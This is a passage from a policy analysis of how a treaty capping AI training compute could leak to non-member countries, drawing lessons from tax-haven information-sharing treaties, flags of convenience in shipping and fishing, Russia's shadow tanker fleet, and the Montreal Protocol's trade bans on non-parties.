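| Immunities granted by the host | Cover the whole site | Exclude inspections under the cap |
| Power to suspend work | Operator must serve the tenant as long as local law allows | Operator may stop work that its home country forbids |
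| Records | Only the tenant knows what ran | Operator keeps logs that its home and host governments can see |
| Subletting | Tenant may pass on capacity freely | Every subtenant accepts the same limits |
| Change of operator | Chip owner may appoint anyone | The state that licensed the chips must approve |

The reach of the members' laws is the most important of these, because operators often work abroad through local subsidiaries that a rule for "American companies" might not cover. A contract's governing-law clause matters much less, because it applies to disputes between the companies and cannot exempt either of them from a government's ban.

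The partners in Stargate UAE have announced their roles but not the terms that would settle the other rows of the table. The first term to look for is probably the power to suspend work, because without it an operator that obeyed an American order to stop could owe the tenant damages.

Two countries with authority over the same cluster may give conflicting orders. If the host orders a run to continue and the operator's home state orders it to stop, the company must break one law or the other. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to negotiate over such competing claims, as they did after the United States passed the CLOUD Act. Each government may also assume that the other is watching the cluster. A treaty could reduce that risk by counting each chip towards one country's cap only, while obliging every member with authority over the site to stop a forbidden run. It could also make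 one member responsible for checking. If the host is outside the agreement, the operator's home state is the natural choice, since its company has the logs.

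## Tax havens: what happened when some countries stayed outside information-sharing treaties

Economists have measured how private wealth leaks into tax havens, a process very similar to leakage from a compute cap, which they cannot yet measure. Since 2009 governments have built two systems for exchanging information on their residents' foreign bank accounts, and some countries stayed out of each. Banking statistics show roughly where the money went.

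### How an account abroad hides its owner

Owning a foreign account is generally legal as long as the owner declares the income, but this is hard for a tax office to check. If a French household keeps its savings in a French bank, the bank reports the interest to the tax authorities, so the household can't leave it out of its tax return. Swiss banks traditionally reported nothing to France, so the French authorities knew only what the household chose to tell them.

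The household can hide its ownership further by paying a corporate service provider, a firm that sets up companies for clients, to register a shell company in Panama. This takes a few hours or days and costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The provider can also supply a nominee, who appears in the paperwork as director or shareholder. The shell company then opens the Swiss account, so the bank's formal customer is Panamanian. The household still controls the money, but its name appears only in the files of the bank or the provider, and only if one of them asked who the beneficial owner was.

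### What the treaties of 2009 did

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they agreed to share bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that fell short and required each to sign at least 12 treaties. All of them promised to do so within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

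These treaties provided information only on request, and the requesting government had to name a taxpayer and explain why it suspected that person. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) points out that governments rarely managed this. The United States made 894 requests under its 80 or more tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

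After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, someone taped one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The tapes reached the newspapers, and the money went back to France.

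Johannesen and Zucman wanted to know how many others had done the same without being taped. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks, gave them confidential figures on the deposits that residents of about 200 countries held in 13 havens. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents had in Switzerland in each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They compared how deposits changed after a pair of countries signed a treaty with how they changed in pairs that did not sign.

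A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to move their money. If tax evaders owned about half the total, their deposits fell by around 22 percent. The treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax, so the financial crisis or some other trend is less likely to explain the fall.

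Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2,700 billion from 2007 to 2011, but havens that signed many treaties lost deposits while those that signed few gained them. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent.

The estimates also allow a rough calculation of leakage. Suppose French residents have $100 billion in havens, including $10 billion in one that signs a treaty with France. In the version of the analysis that weights treaties by importance, that haven loses about 14 percent of its French deposits, or $1.4 billion. The other havens gain about 1.2 percent on their $90 billion, or $1.1 billion. On these figures, roughly four-fifths of the money that leaves goes to another haven. The gains went to havens that had no treaty with the saver's country.

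Estimates of how much money other havens gained are less certain than estimates of how much the signing haven lost. In their strictest test, which controlled for anything that affected a particular country or haven in a particular year, Johannesen and Zucman still found that the signer lost a modest amount after a treaty, but they could no longer detect the shift to other havens. They also could not directly observe whether people who left their money in place had started to declare it. Swiss figures suggest that most had not. EU residents declared only 10 to 20 percent of their interest income from Switzerland, and a new treaty made no visible difference.

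### Automatic reporting and the country that stayed out

Under the second system, a tax authority no longer had to suspect someone before it could get their account information. The Common Reporting Standard, which governments agreed in 2014, requires banks to identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax authority every year. That authority automatically passes the information to the owner's home country. Exchanges began in 2017. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that by 2022, 118 tax administrations were taking part, including the main offshore centres, and the system covered about €12.6 trillion.

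The United States, the world's largest financial centre, did not join the Common Reporting Standard. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) tested whether a large outsider attracts the money that leaves participating countries. Using data from late 2014 to late 2017, it compared the deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held in havens, and then in the United States, with those they held in other countries that are not havens.

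After a haven passed its reporting law, its deposits fell by 11.9 percent relative to the comparison group, about $46 billion in all. The article published in 2020 gives 11.5 percent. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9 percent, or about $60 billion, around the time reporting began in most countries. Deposits did not change in ordinary countries or in other places that might have attracted secretive savers.

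The evidence that the standard caused the rise in foreign deposits in the United States is weaker than the evidence that it caused the fall in havens. Dozens of havens and other countries adopted the standard at different dates, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the fall. The rise happened in a single country, and anything else that drew foreign deposits there in early 2016 would look the same in the data. The rise was also larger than the fall in the havens, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere. Casi and colleagues warn against attributing the whole rise to the standard.

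Even so, automatic reporting worked much better than the 2009 treaties. The best evidence comes from Danish tax records, because researchers could compare what foreign banks reported with what people had declared. Parrinello reports that the standard may have closed up to 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. But Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, and the wealth that havens report is still about 40 percent below independent estimates of what they hold.

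Part of the difference comes from countries that joined but did not enforce the rules. In research that Parrinello summarises, strong enforcement by a haven increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement had no effect. A compute agreement could have the same problem if members sign it but avoid inspecting their data centres.

The rest comes from gaps in the rules. A company that earns most of its income from real business counts as "active", and its bank does not have to report who owns it. The company first declares its own status, and a bank that wants to keep the client has little reason to question it. The American chip rule's exemption for recommender systems has a similar weakness. Some owners bought property, which the standard does not cover. About $45 billion went from havens into British real estate between 2013 and 2016. Others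 bought citizenship in another country so that their bank would report to the wrong government.

Banks can also pass the duty to report accounts to someone else. An Isle of Man bank whose records leaked was not responsible for reporting 81 percent of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which were controlled by the clients they were supposed to report. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) also found that the clients most at risk of being reported had tended to close their accounts in advance.

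### The large outsider

The United States does exchange some information under its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), but it receives more than it provides. Foreign banks must report their American customers in detail, but Godar and Vergara (2026) note in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that American banks do not have to identify or report the people behind accounts held by companies. If a Mexican owns an American account through a shell company, Mexico may therefore not learn of it, even though the two countries exchange data.

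Latin America has the most to lose from this, because its residents keep an estimated 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States, compared with 13 percent for residents of Europe and Central Asia. On paper, automatic exchange covers 76 percent of Latin America's offshore wealth, but the figure drops to 44 percent if the wealth in the United States remains largely secret.

Other countries are outside the system because they can't meet its conditions. To receive data, a country normally has to collect and send data of the same quality, and many poor countries lack the staff, computer systems and data protection to do so. Automatic exchange misses 37 percent of the offshore wealth owned by residents of sub-Saharan Africa and 48 percent of that owned by residents of the Middle East and North Africa. Godar and Vergara suggest sending the poorest countries information without asking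 for any in return. A compute agreement would have the same problem with a government like Malaysia's.

*A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) recommended international pressure on the United States to join, but the country still has not joined. The governments that forced 42 havens to make promises in five days have found no comparable threat to use against the world's largest economy.

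### How much wealth is offshore now

The latest estimate of offshore wealth is in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, by Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris. The estimate is based on a gap in international statistics. When a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records a liability to a foreign owner, but neither France nor Switzerland records an asset. Countries together therefore report more liabilities than assets, and most of the difference is wealth held offshore.

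Households had about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, equal to about 10 percent of world GDP or 7 percent of household financial wealth. Neither share has changed much since 2001, but less of the money is now hidden. Before the reforms, 90 to 95 percent of offshore wealth probably went undeclared, whereas the Danish data suggest that only 17 percent of Danes' foreign wealth is still hidden. People apparently have other reasons to bank abroad, so total offshore wealth is a poor measure of whether the rules work. Likewise, the growth of data centres in countries outside the agreement would be a poor measure of how many developers were escaping a compute cap.

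Offshore wealth has moved between countries, though. Switzerland managed almost half of the total before the financial crisis and 22 percent in 2023. Between 2001 and 2023, Hong Kong's share rose from 4 to 20 percent, Britain's from 8 to 20 percent, and that of the United States from 2 to 10 percent. Asian growth explains some of this shift. Hong Kong also takes part in the reporting standard, so secrecy alone does not explain its rise.

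### Buying a company without showing a passport

All these systems rely on someone knowing who owns a company. International rules require that authorities be able to find out, which in practice means that firms selling companies must check their customers' identities. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In some, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, or for Muslim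 charities in Saudi Arabia. In further versions, the consultant mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. On average, a customer had to approach about 12 providers to be offered an anonymous company. Providers were no more likely to follow the rules when the customer mentioned them or the penalties for breaking them. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer providers asked for certified documents.

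Firms that set up companies for customers followed the rules more often in tax havens than in rich countries. A customer had to make more than 25 approaches to get an anonymous company in a haven, but only about ten in an OECD country. American providers seldom replied, but in the separate American sample, 41.5 percent of those that did reply asked for no documents. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a study of 1,639 firms, also found lower compliance in OECD countries. This is probably because havens had been under pressure for years to regulate these firms, while the United States did not license them.

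The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Result of an approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Some identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
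| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

The lists of providers differed between the rounds, so the small changes may mean little, but there is no sign of improvement. Some providers that offered a company by email might also have asked for a passport before forming it. Many governments had created public registers of beneficial owners in the meantime, but several of these accept whatever a company declares. The British register, for example, had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A chip register that relied on the buyer's own statement of who owns it would not have helped with Megaspeed.

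### Putting pressure on those who stay out

FATCA is the clearest example of a tool that works without the consent of the haven's government. A foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers loses 30 percent of the interest, dividends and similar payments it receives from the United States. Almost every large bank holds American securities, for itself or its clients, so refusing is very expensive. By 2022 the United States had agreements with 113 countries to make the reporting possible. Casi and colleagues cite research finding that the law reduced Americans' use of havens to invest secretly in the United States, though some apparently switched to property and art.

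The threat works because the bank needs the American market more than it needs a few American clients. A small country could not make the same threat, and a coalition could do so only if it controlled something the outsiders needed, which for compute would be the chips.

The European Union tried a different kind of withholding in 2005. Banks in Switzerland and several other havens had to withhold tax from the interest they paid to EU residents, but could keep the residents' names secret. Because the badly drafted rule did not apply to accounts held by companies, residents could easily avoid the tax by using a shell company. Faye and colleagues note that Swiss deposits owned by Europeans dropped sharply that year, while those owned by entities in other financial centres rose by a matching amount.

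Lists of uncooperative countries take less effort and produce quick promises, but they encourage countries to do the minimum. In 2009 a haven could leave the OECD's list by signing 12 treaties with any partners, and almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens, which helped no tax office. A full network between the 52 havens and all their possible partners would have needed about 11,000 treaties. If a compute coalition published a similar list, it should judge countries by whether their large clusters are open to inspection, not by how many documents they have signed.

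Lists of tax havens also tend to omit powerful countries. The European Union's October 2025 list included Guam and the US Virgin Islands but not the United States.

### The minimum tax and the American exemption

Companies use havens too, mostly by recording profits there. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Its designers assumed that some countries would not cooperate, and gave other governments the right to collect any part of the minimum tax that a low-tax country does not collect.

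Suppose a group earns $100 million in a haven and pays 5 percent tax there. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, it owes another $10 million. The haven can collect this first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country of the group's ultimate parent collects it. If that country has no top-up rule either, the other countries where the group operates share the $10 million. The group pays the same amount in each case, so the haven gains nothing by staying out and loses revenue it could have collected.

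Compute accounting could use the same order. A cluster would count toward the host country's total if the host is a member, and otherwise toward the total of the first member among the owner's, operator's and user's countries, in that order. A developer could still escape the cap by keeping all of these outside the agreement, but this is much harder than finding one lax host. Hosts would need a different reward for joining, however, because a compute cap only limits them, while a haven that adopts the top-up tax receives money.

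The weak point of the minimum tax turned out to be the United States, which would not accept other governments taxing its companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American multinationals. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed in June to exempt those multinationals, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the more than 140 countries in the OECD's tax forum adopted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Multinationals with an American parent no longer face the two backstop rules, under which a parent's country or third countries collect the missing tax. They still pay the domestic top-up taxes of countries where they operate.

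The American government argues that the United States already has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, so a second one would be redundant. But the international rules test each country separately, while the American tax lets a company average its foreign profits, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in a haven. Without the exemption, however, the United States might have retaliated and other countries might have abandoned the international minimum tax altogether.

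A large country could make the same argument about a compute cap, claiming that its own safety law was equivalent and demanding that members stop counting what its companies do elsewhere. The treaty would need a test of equivalence, written before anyone asks for an exemption, that requires the same thresholds and the same access for inspectors. In the tax case, the United States accepted that host countries could tax what happened on their own territory but rejected rules that followed its companies abroad, which suggests that a compute treaty's territorial rules would be more likely to survive such a bargain.

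### How far the comparison holds for compute

A tax haven can earn a lot for its size from money that is minor to the countries losing it, and a large data centre can do the same for a small economy. Staying outside an agreement is also likely to become more profitable as more countries join, because the remaining outsiders get more of the business. Johannesen and Zucman found that deposits moved to the havens that had avoided both the treaties and the European withholding tax. They concluded that one comprehensive agreement would work better than signing up havens one at a time. A compute cap could be designed to enter into force only when most of the countries that could plausibly host large data centres have joined. Miotti's draft, by contrast, would need only two ratifications.

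Money is much easier to move than a cluster. The French heiress's manager could have sent $160 million to Singapore in a day without anyone there building anything. A large cluster takes months or years to build, which gives members time to react and should make leakage lower than the four-fifths in the deposit data. This advantage ends when training finishes, because the developer can then copy the model across a border almost as easily as moving money.

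Partial failure may also do far more harm with compute caps than with taxes. A tax office that recovers 70 percent of the revenue it was missing has done very well. Stopping 70 percent of the excess compute would also be a success if the purpose of a cap is to slow AI development generally. It would not be enough for MIRI's purpose, which is to prevent even one catastrophic training run.

Tax authorities can work with data they receive once a year because they can still collect the tax afterwards, with interest and a fine. A large training run can finish in two months, so an annual report might reach the developer's government ten months after the model was complete. Cloud providers would therefore have to report large jobs before they start or while they are running, and someone would need the power to stop those jobs.

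## Flags of convenience: ships registered where the rules are weakest

Shipowners can legally choose which country's rules apply to their ships, so they do not need secrecy, unlike savers who rely on a bank's silence to avoid tax. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, called its flag state (British government, *Shipping fleet statistics*, 2026). On the high seas, normally only the flag state has authority over the ship. It certifies that the ship is safe and enforces the treaties it has joined. A treaty that limits fishing does not apply to ships whose flag state has not joined it.

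Registration therefore ties a ship to a country, but only weakly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term, and no binding international framework governs registration, according to Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations*. In April 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved its *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships*, which encourage registries to check documents consistently. Countries may use the guidelines "at their discretion".

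### How registries compete

A traditional register takes only ships with owners or crews from its own country. An open registry also takes foreign-owned ships, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. Some open registries welcome any foreign vessel that pays a fee, according to the environmental group EJF (2021), which studied fishing fleets. Other countries don't advertise for foreign ships, but their company law lets foreigners own much of the fleet through local firms.

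The registry earns fees from ships that may never visit, and the owner gets low taxes, a free choice of crew and sometimes a government that checks very little. A registry that raises its standards risks losing ships to a more lenient one. Still, registries differ in what they accept. A survey by the UN's food agency, FAO, found that Belize refused vessels over a certain age, while the Cook Islands accepted older ones under certain conditions.

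Open registries now dominate shipping. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN trade body UNCTAD, gives the weight that ships of the largest registries and the largest owners could carry at the start of 2026, in millions of deadweight tons.

| Flag | Capacity | Owners' country | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

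These three flags hold about 44 percent of the world fleet's capacity, which was 2.53 billion deadweight tons according to *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). The ten largest open registries together held 55 percent of the merchant fleet in 2025, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships flew the Greek flag that year. A treaty that limited shipping by flag would count more than a sixth of the world's capacity toward Liberia's limit and very little toward Greece's.

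### What ports can do

The flag matters less once a ship enters a foreign port, because the port is another country's territory. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships, check their certificates, equipment and working conditions, and detain any ship with serious defects until the owner repairs it. Several shipping conventions require ports to give ships from countries that have not joined "no more favourable treatment" than ships from those that have. Ships from a country that stays out of such a convention must therefore still follow its rules if they want to trade with countries that joined.

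Port authorities also pool their inspection results. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, the authorities of European countries and Canada put flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors have detained their ships. A similar agreement based in Tokyo covers Asia and the Pacific. Ships with poorly ranked flags face more inspections, and the delays may cost owners more than they saved on fees by choosing those flags.

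Panama's recent history suggests that registries care about the lists, even though they compete for fees. Lloyd's List reported that Panama was on the Paris grey list while its fleet was shrinking, partly because it was removing tankers that evaded sanctions. Panama then tightened its screening of new ships and began targeting high-risk vessels before they reached European ports. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that it has since regained its white-list status, while losing about 5 percent of its tonnage.

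The other large open registries also score well. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include detentions and the treaties a country has ratified. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own ships under these flags, but it still suggests that a registry can be open without being lax. Insurers and cargo owners also avoid bad ships, so it is harder to tell how much of this is due to the ports.

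A more basic limit of port inspections is that they show a ship's condition but much less about what it did at sea, which is what matters in regulating fishing.

### The tuna boats that changed flags

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. In the 1990s, boats could fish for Atlantic bluefin outside those limits by flying the flags of Belize, Honduras or Panama. These countries were not members, so they broke no promise. But the boats fished the same stock as everyone else, so every ton they took offset some of the members' restraint. This is the closest parallel to a compute cap that some countries have not joined.

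ICCAT first collected evidence. According to FAO's list of the commission's measures, from 1994 it asked members to report sightings of boats that ignored its rules. Importers also needed a document for each shipment of bluefin that identified the flag of the boat that caught it. By October 1996 these documents showed that Panama was still exporting significant amounts to Japan. Japan was an ICCAT member, so even boats that could avoid the members' fishing rules had their best customers in a member country.

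ICCAT then told its members to stop importing Atlantic bluefin from Belize and Honduras (ICCAT 1996). The United States stopped in August 1997, according to its fisheries service (NMFS 1997). ICCAT gave Panama until 1 January 1998 to show that it had changed (ICCAT 1996). All three countries eventually satisfied the commission.

| Flag state | What it did | When ICCAT recommended ending the bluefin ban |
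|---|---|---|
| Panama | Improved its cooperation with ICCAT | 1999 |
| Honduras | Joined ICCAT and sharply cut its tuna fleet | 2001 |
| Belize | Passed new laws and began to license and monitor its boats | 2002 |

The Panamanian decision is in ICCAT (1999). ICCAT (2001) gives Honduras's joining date as 30 January 2000, but ICCAT (2002), which ended a separate ban on bigeye tuna, gives a date one year later. ICCAT (2002) also let Belize back into the market, while noting that the country still had more to do.

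Before registering a vessel, Honduras made its owner swear that it would not fish for tuna, or else printed the prohibition on the certificate. Owners could obey, lie or register elsewhere. Many probably registered elsewhere, because trade bans had to be extended to new countries. ICCAT asked for a ban on bluefin from Equatorial Guinea when it lifted the one on Panama. A few years later, NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures* proposed ending the American bans on Honduras, Belize and St Vincent and starting new ones on Sierra Leone, Georgia and landlocked Bolivia. The proposal does not trace individual boats, so the inference that owners switched flags rests on the order in which countries were banned.

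The same proposal contained a better answer, which was to ban imports from any vessel on ICCAT's list of illegal boats. A boat stays on such a list even if it changes flag. ICCAT also replaced the import form with a fuller catch document, which tracks the fish from the boat to the buyer.

DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, found that persuading non-member flag states to join fishing agreements had met with little success, and looked to market power instead. The three bans support this view. Each target changed its behaviour within about five years, after earlier requests had failed. It helped that bluefin was a minor business that the flag states could give up at little cost. A country that had built its economy around hosting data centres would hold out for longer.

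The bans did not end flags of convenience in fishing. Oceana's *Who really calls the shots at sea* reports that foreign companies still register their large fishing vessels most often in Panama, Belize and Honduras. Oceana's *Beyond the Flag* (2025) could not identify a legal owner for more than 60 percent of the world's large fishing vessels. *Whose Flag is it Anyway?*, Oceana's study of Panama's fishing fleet, found that only 3.1 percent of 1,433 port visits were to ports in Panama. More than twenty years after the first ban, importers were still threatening Panama with the loss of a market. In 2019 the European Union warned it, for the second time, that it could lose access to the EU seafood market over illegal fishing.

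### Tankers with false flags

Even lax registries have recently turned away some oil tankers. Since 2022 Russia has assembled a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers to get around Western sanctions, and until recently it kept them off its own register to hide the connection. Britain has sanctioned 655 of these vessels and the EU 677, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*, and many are on both lists. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* gives a wider count of more than 2,100 vessels across all sanctioned trades.

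These tankers began with ordinary open registries. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience*, from a research centre that tracks Russian energy exports, found that they had used 46 registries since the invasion of Ukraine. The international transport workers' union classes half of those as flags of convenience. Western governments then pressed Panama, Barbados, Cameroon and others to remove the ships from their registries. Many owners turned to false flags, claiming a nationality that no government had given the ship. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* describes companies that use authentic-looking websites to pose as a country's official registry, in some cases for countries that have no international registry.

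A false flag is risky because it leaves the ship without nationality, so no government can object when a foreign navy stops it. Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, counts 18 boardings or attempted boardings of tankers between December 2024 and August 2026, mainly by France, Sweden and an EU naval force. EU forces made their sixth boarding in August (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*).

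Boarding a ship is much easier than seizing it. On 1 December 2026, Spanish sailors under EU command boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and then let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 lets a navy check a ship's nationality but does not automatically let it seize the ship for breaking sanctions.

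Countries that hold a tanker have to look after it. British forces seized the Smyrtos in the English Channel in June 2026. *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that more than five months later the ship was still anchored off the south coast, with over 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude on board and no date for moving it. France stopped the Boracay in September 2025, and a court later sentenced its captain in absentia to a year in prison. The tanker was out of service for two months and reappeared in January under a new name and the Russian flag.

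Still, false flags have become less common among Russia's tankers since their peak in 2025. PISM, citing CREA, gives 15 falsely flagged tankers in December 2024, 138 in July 2025 and 48 a year later. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* also cites the centre but gives a peak of 101 in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026. Both sets of figures show a fall of more than half. Worldwide, though, the IMO's list of falsely flagged ships of all kinds grew from 529 in April 2026 to 587 in November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Better reporting may explain part of the rise.

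Many of the tankers found a government that would protect them. From January 2025 to June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, 93 of them already under sanctions. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* points out that they had few other flags left, because friendly registries were closing and detentions were increasing. Others got genuine registrations under less credible flags, such as those of Equatorial Guinea and Sierra Leone, two of the countries whose tuna ICCAT once targeted.

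*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that moving to the Russian flag stops navies from boarding these ships as stateless, but also means Russia can no longer deny responsibility for them. Russia has not become more cooperative as a result. Its warships and aircraft now escort some tankers, and in May 2025 Estonia gave up an attempt to detain one because of its Russian escort.

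The tankers also changed their routes. After the British seizure, some avoided British waters, and after Sweden detained several ships, traffic increased near the German coast. This is leakage between countries that all support the sanctions but enforce them differently. PISM concludes that the interventions have raised the fleet's costs but have not lastingly reduced its activity. Schuler reports that sanctioned tankers still carried 69 percent of Russia's seaborne crude in October 2026. But tankers under British sanctions loaded 28 percent less oil in the following year.

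France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed in Paris on 4 December to step up boardings and inspections (gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026)), though EU Insider counts only 17 states, Ukraine and the EU as signatories. European countries had already seized more than a dozen tankers in 2026, according to Irish (2026), in *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia's shadow fleet*.

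### Why registration is a poor basis for counting compute

In computing, the closest equivalent to a ship's flag is the country where a company is registered. If an agreement counted chips toward that country's cap, a developer could remove 50,000 of them from a member's total by selling the company that holds them to a new company in another country. A company is no harder to re-register than a ship, and 72 of the tankers that ended up on the Russian register had changed flags every three to four months on average after they came under sanctions.

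A cap that counts compute by owner is stronger if it traces the ultimate parent, just as UNCTAD's figures by owner are a better guide to who controls shipping than its figures by flag. But UNCTAD leaves ships under 1,000 gross tons out of its ownership figures because it doesn't always know who really owns them. Megaspeed's true ownership was also hard to establish, and its cargo, AI chips, was far more valuable.

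Permanent identification numbers have worked better at sea. The IMO gives each ship a number that stays the same through every change of name, owner and flag, so the Boracay is still recognisable as the Phoenix. ICCAT's list of illegal boats works for the same reason. The chip tracking in MIRI's draft could use permanent numbers too. Members of a compute agreement would also need records before they threatened anyone. ICCAT knew whom to ban because Japanese importers had the paperwork, whereas Malaysia still lacks complete records for Nvidia's chips.

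### What would be the port for a data centre?

Countries can set conditions on ships because ships have to visit their ports. Data centres stay in one place, but they need supplies from outside, and each of these gives some government a chance to set conditions too.

Chips are the best candidate for leverage over compute havens, because operators keep needing replacements and newer models. A seller could refuse a new shipment until inspectors had seen the last one. The ozone treaty used similar leverage by banning trade with non-parties. But a cluster can run for years on the chips it has, so sellers would have fewer chances to require inspections than ports have with tankers, which must return after every voyage.

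Members could also block network traffic to a haven, but this would be a weaker measure. It would hurt a cloud company with remote customers, but a training run needs very little traffic once the data are on site, and the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 brought their data in suitcases. Members could also apply pressure through banks, insurers and maintenance firms. ICDS recommends that Europe use its financial system, services and market access against tankers that no navy can lawfully board. The same measures would work on a data centre with foreign lenders or a foreign operator, but would do little to a cluster that a government paid for and ran itself.

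The developer may also need buyers for the finished model, as the fishing ships did for their tuna. A buyer can't tell where a model came from by looking at it, so an import ban would need something like the catch document, a record that follows the model from the training run to the customer.

A cluster is also much harder to move than a ship. Tankers avoided stricter inspections by going around Africa, but the owner of a one-gigawatt site would have to dismantle it, ship the servers and find another gigawatt of power. The host government can therefore inspect the site or cut its electricity at any time, as a port can inspect or detain a ship while it is docked. This is a strong argument for a host basis wherever the host is a member. A haven that later joins also brings its clusters under the agreement, because it can't get rid of a data centre as easily as Honduras could satisfy ICCAT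 by striking boats off its register and leaving them to find another flag.

The same immobility protects the cluster if its host is outside the agreement. Members can wait for a tanker to enter their waters, and Article 110 at least lets them check its flag on the high seas. A data centre in a non-party stays on that country's territory, where no equivalent rule lets foreign inspectors in, even if nobody knows who owns the chips. A powerful ally could also protect the haven, as Russia now protects its tankers. Members could then put pressure on the developer only by withholding something it still needs from them. A developer that already has its chips and wants the model only for its own use may need nothing until the hardware wears out.

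## The Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-parties as a model for chip supply

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, announced in advance its trade bans on countries that did not join. The tuna commission, by contrast, banned imports from Belize, Honduras and Panama only after years of collecting evidence against their boats. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so it is the most encouraging precedent for keeping chips away from compute havens.

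Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the Protocol controlled, in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a factory that moved to a non-party would have cancelled out a member's cuts. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Later decisions required a near-complete phase-out by the end of 1995.

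### The clauses of Article 4

Article 4 covers trade with non-parties. The table is based on the article's 1987 wording, given in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, and on the history in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

| Subject | What the 1987 text required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Members stop buying them from non-parties within a year of the treaty's start | Ban began on 1 January 1990 |
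| Exports of the chemicals | Developing-country members stop selling them to non-parties from 1993 | An amendment extended the ban to all members |
| Products containing them | Members list these within three years, then stop importing them from non-parties | List took effect in May 1992, with a year to impose the ban |
| Products made with them | Members study within five years whether a ban is feasible | Members decided in 1993 that it was not |
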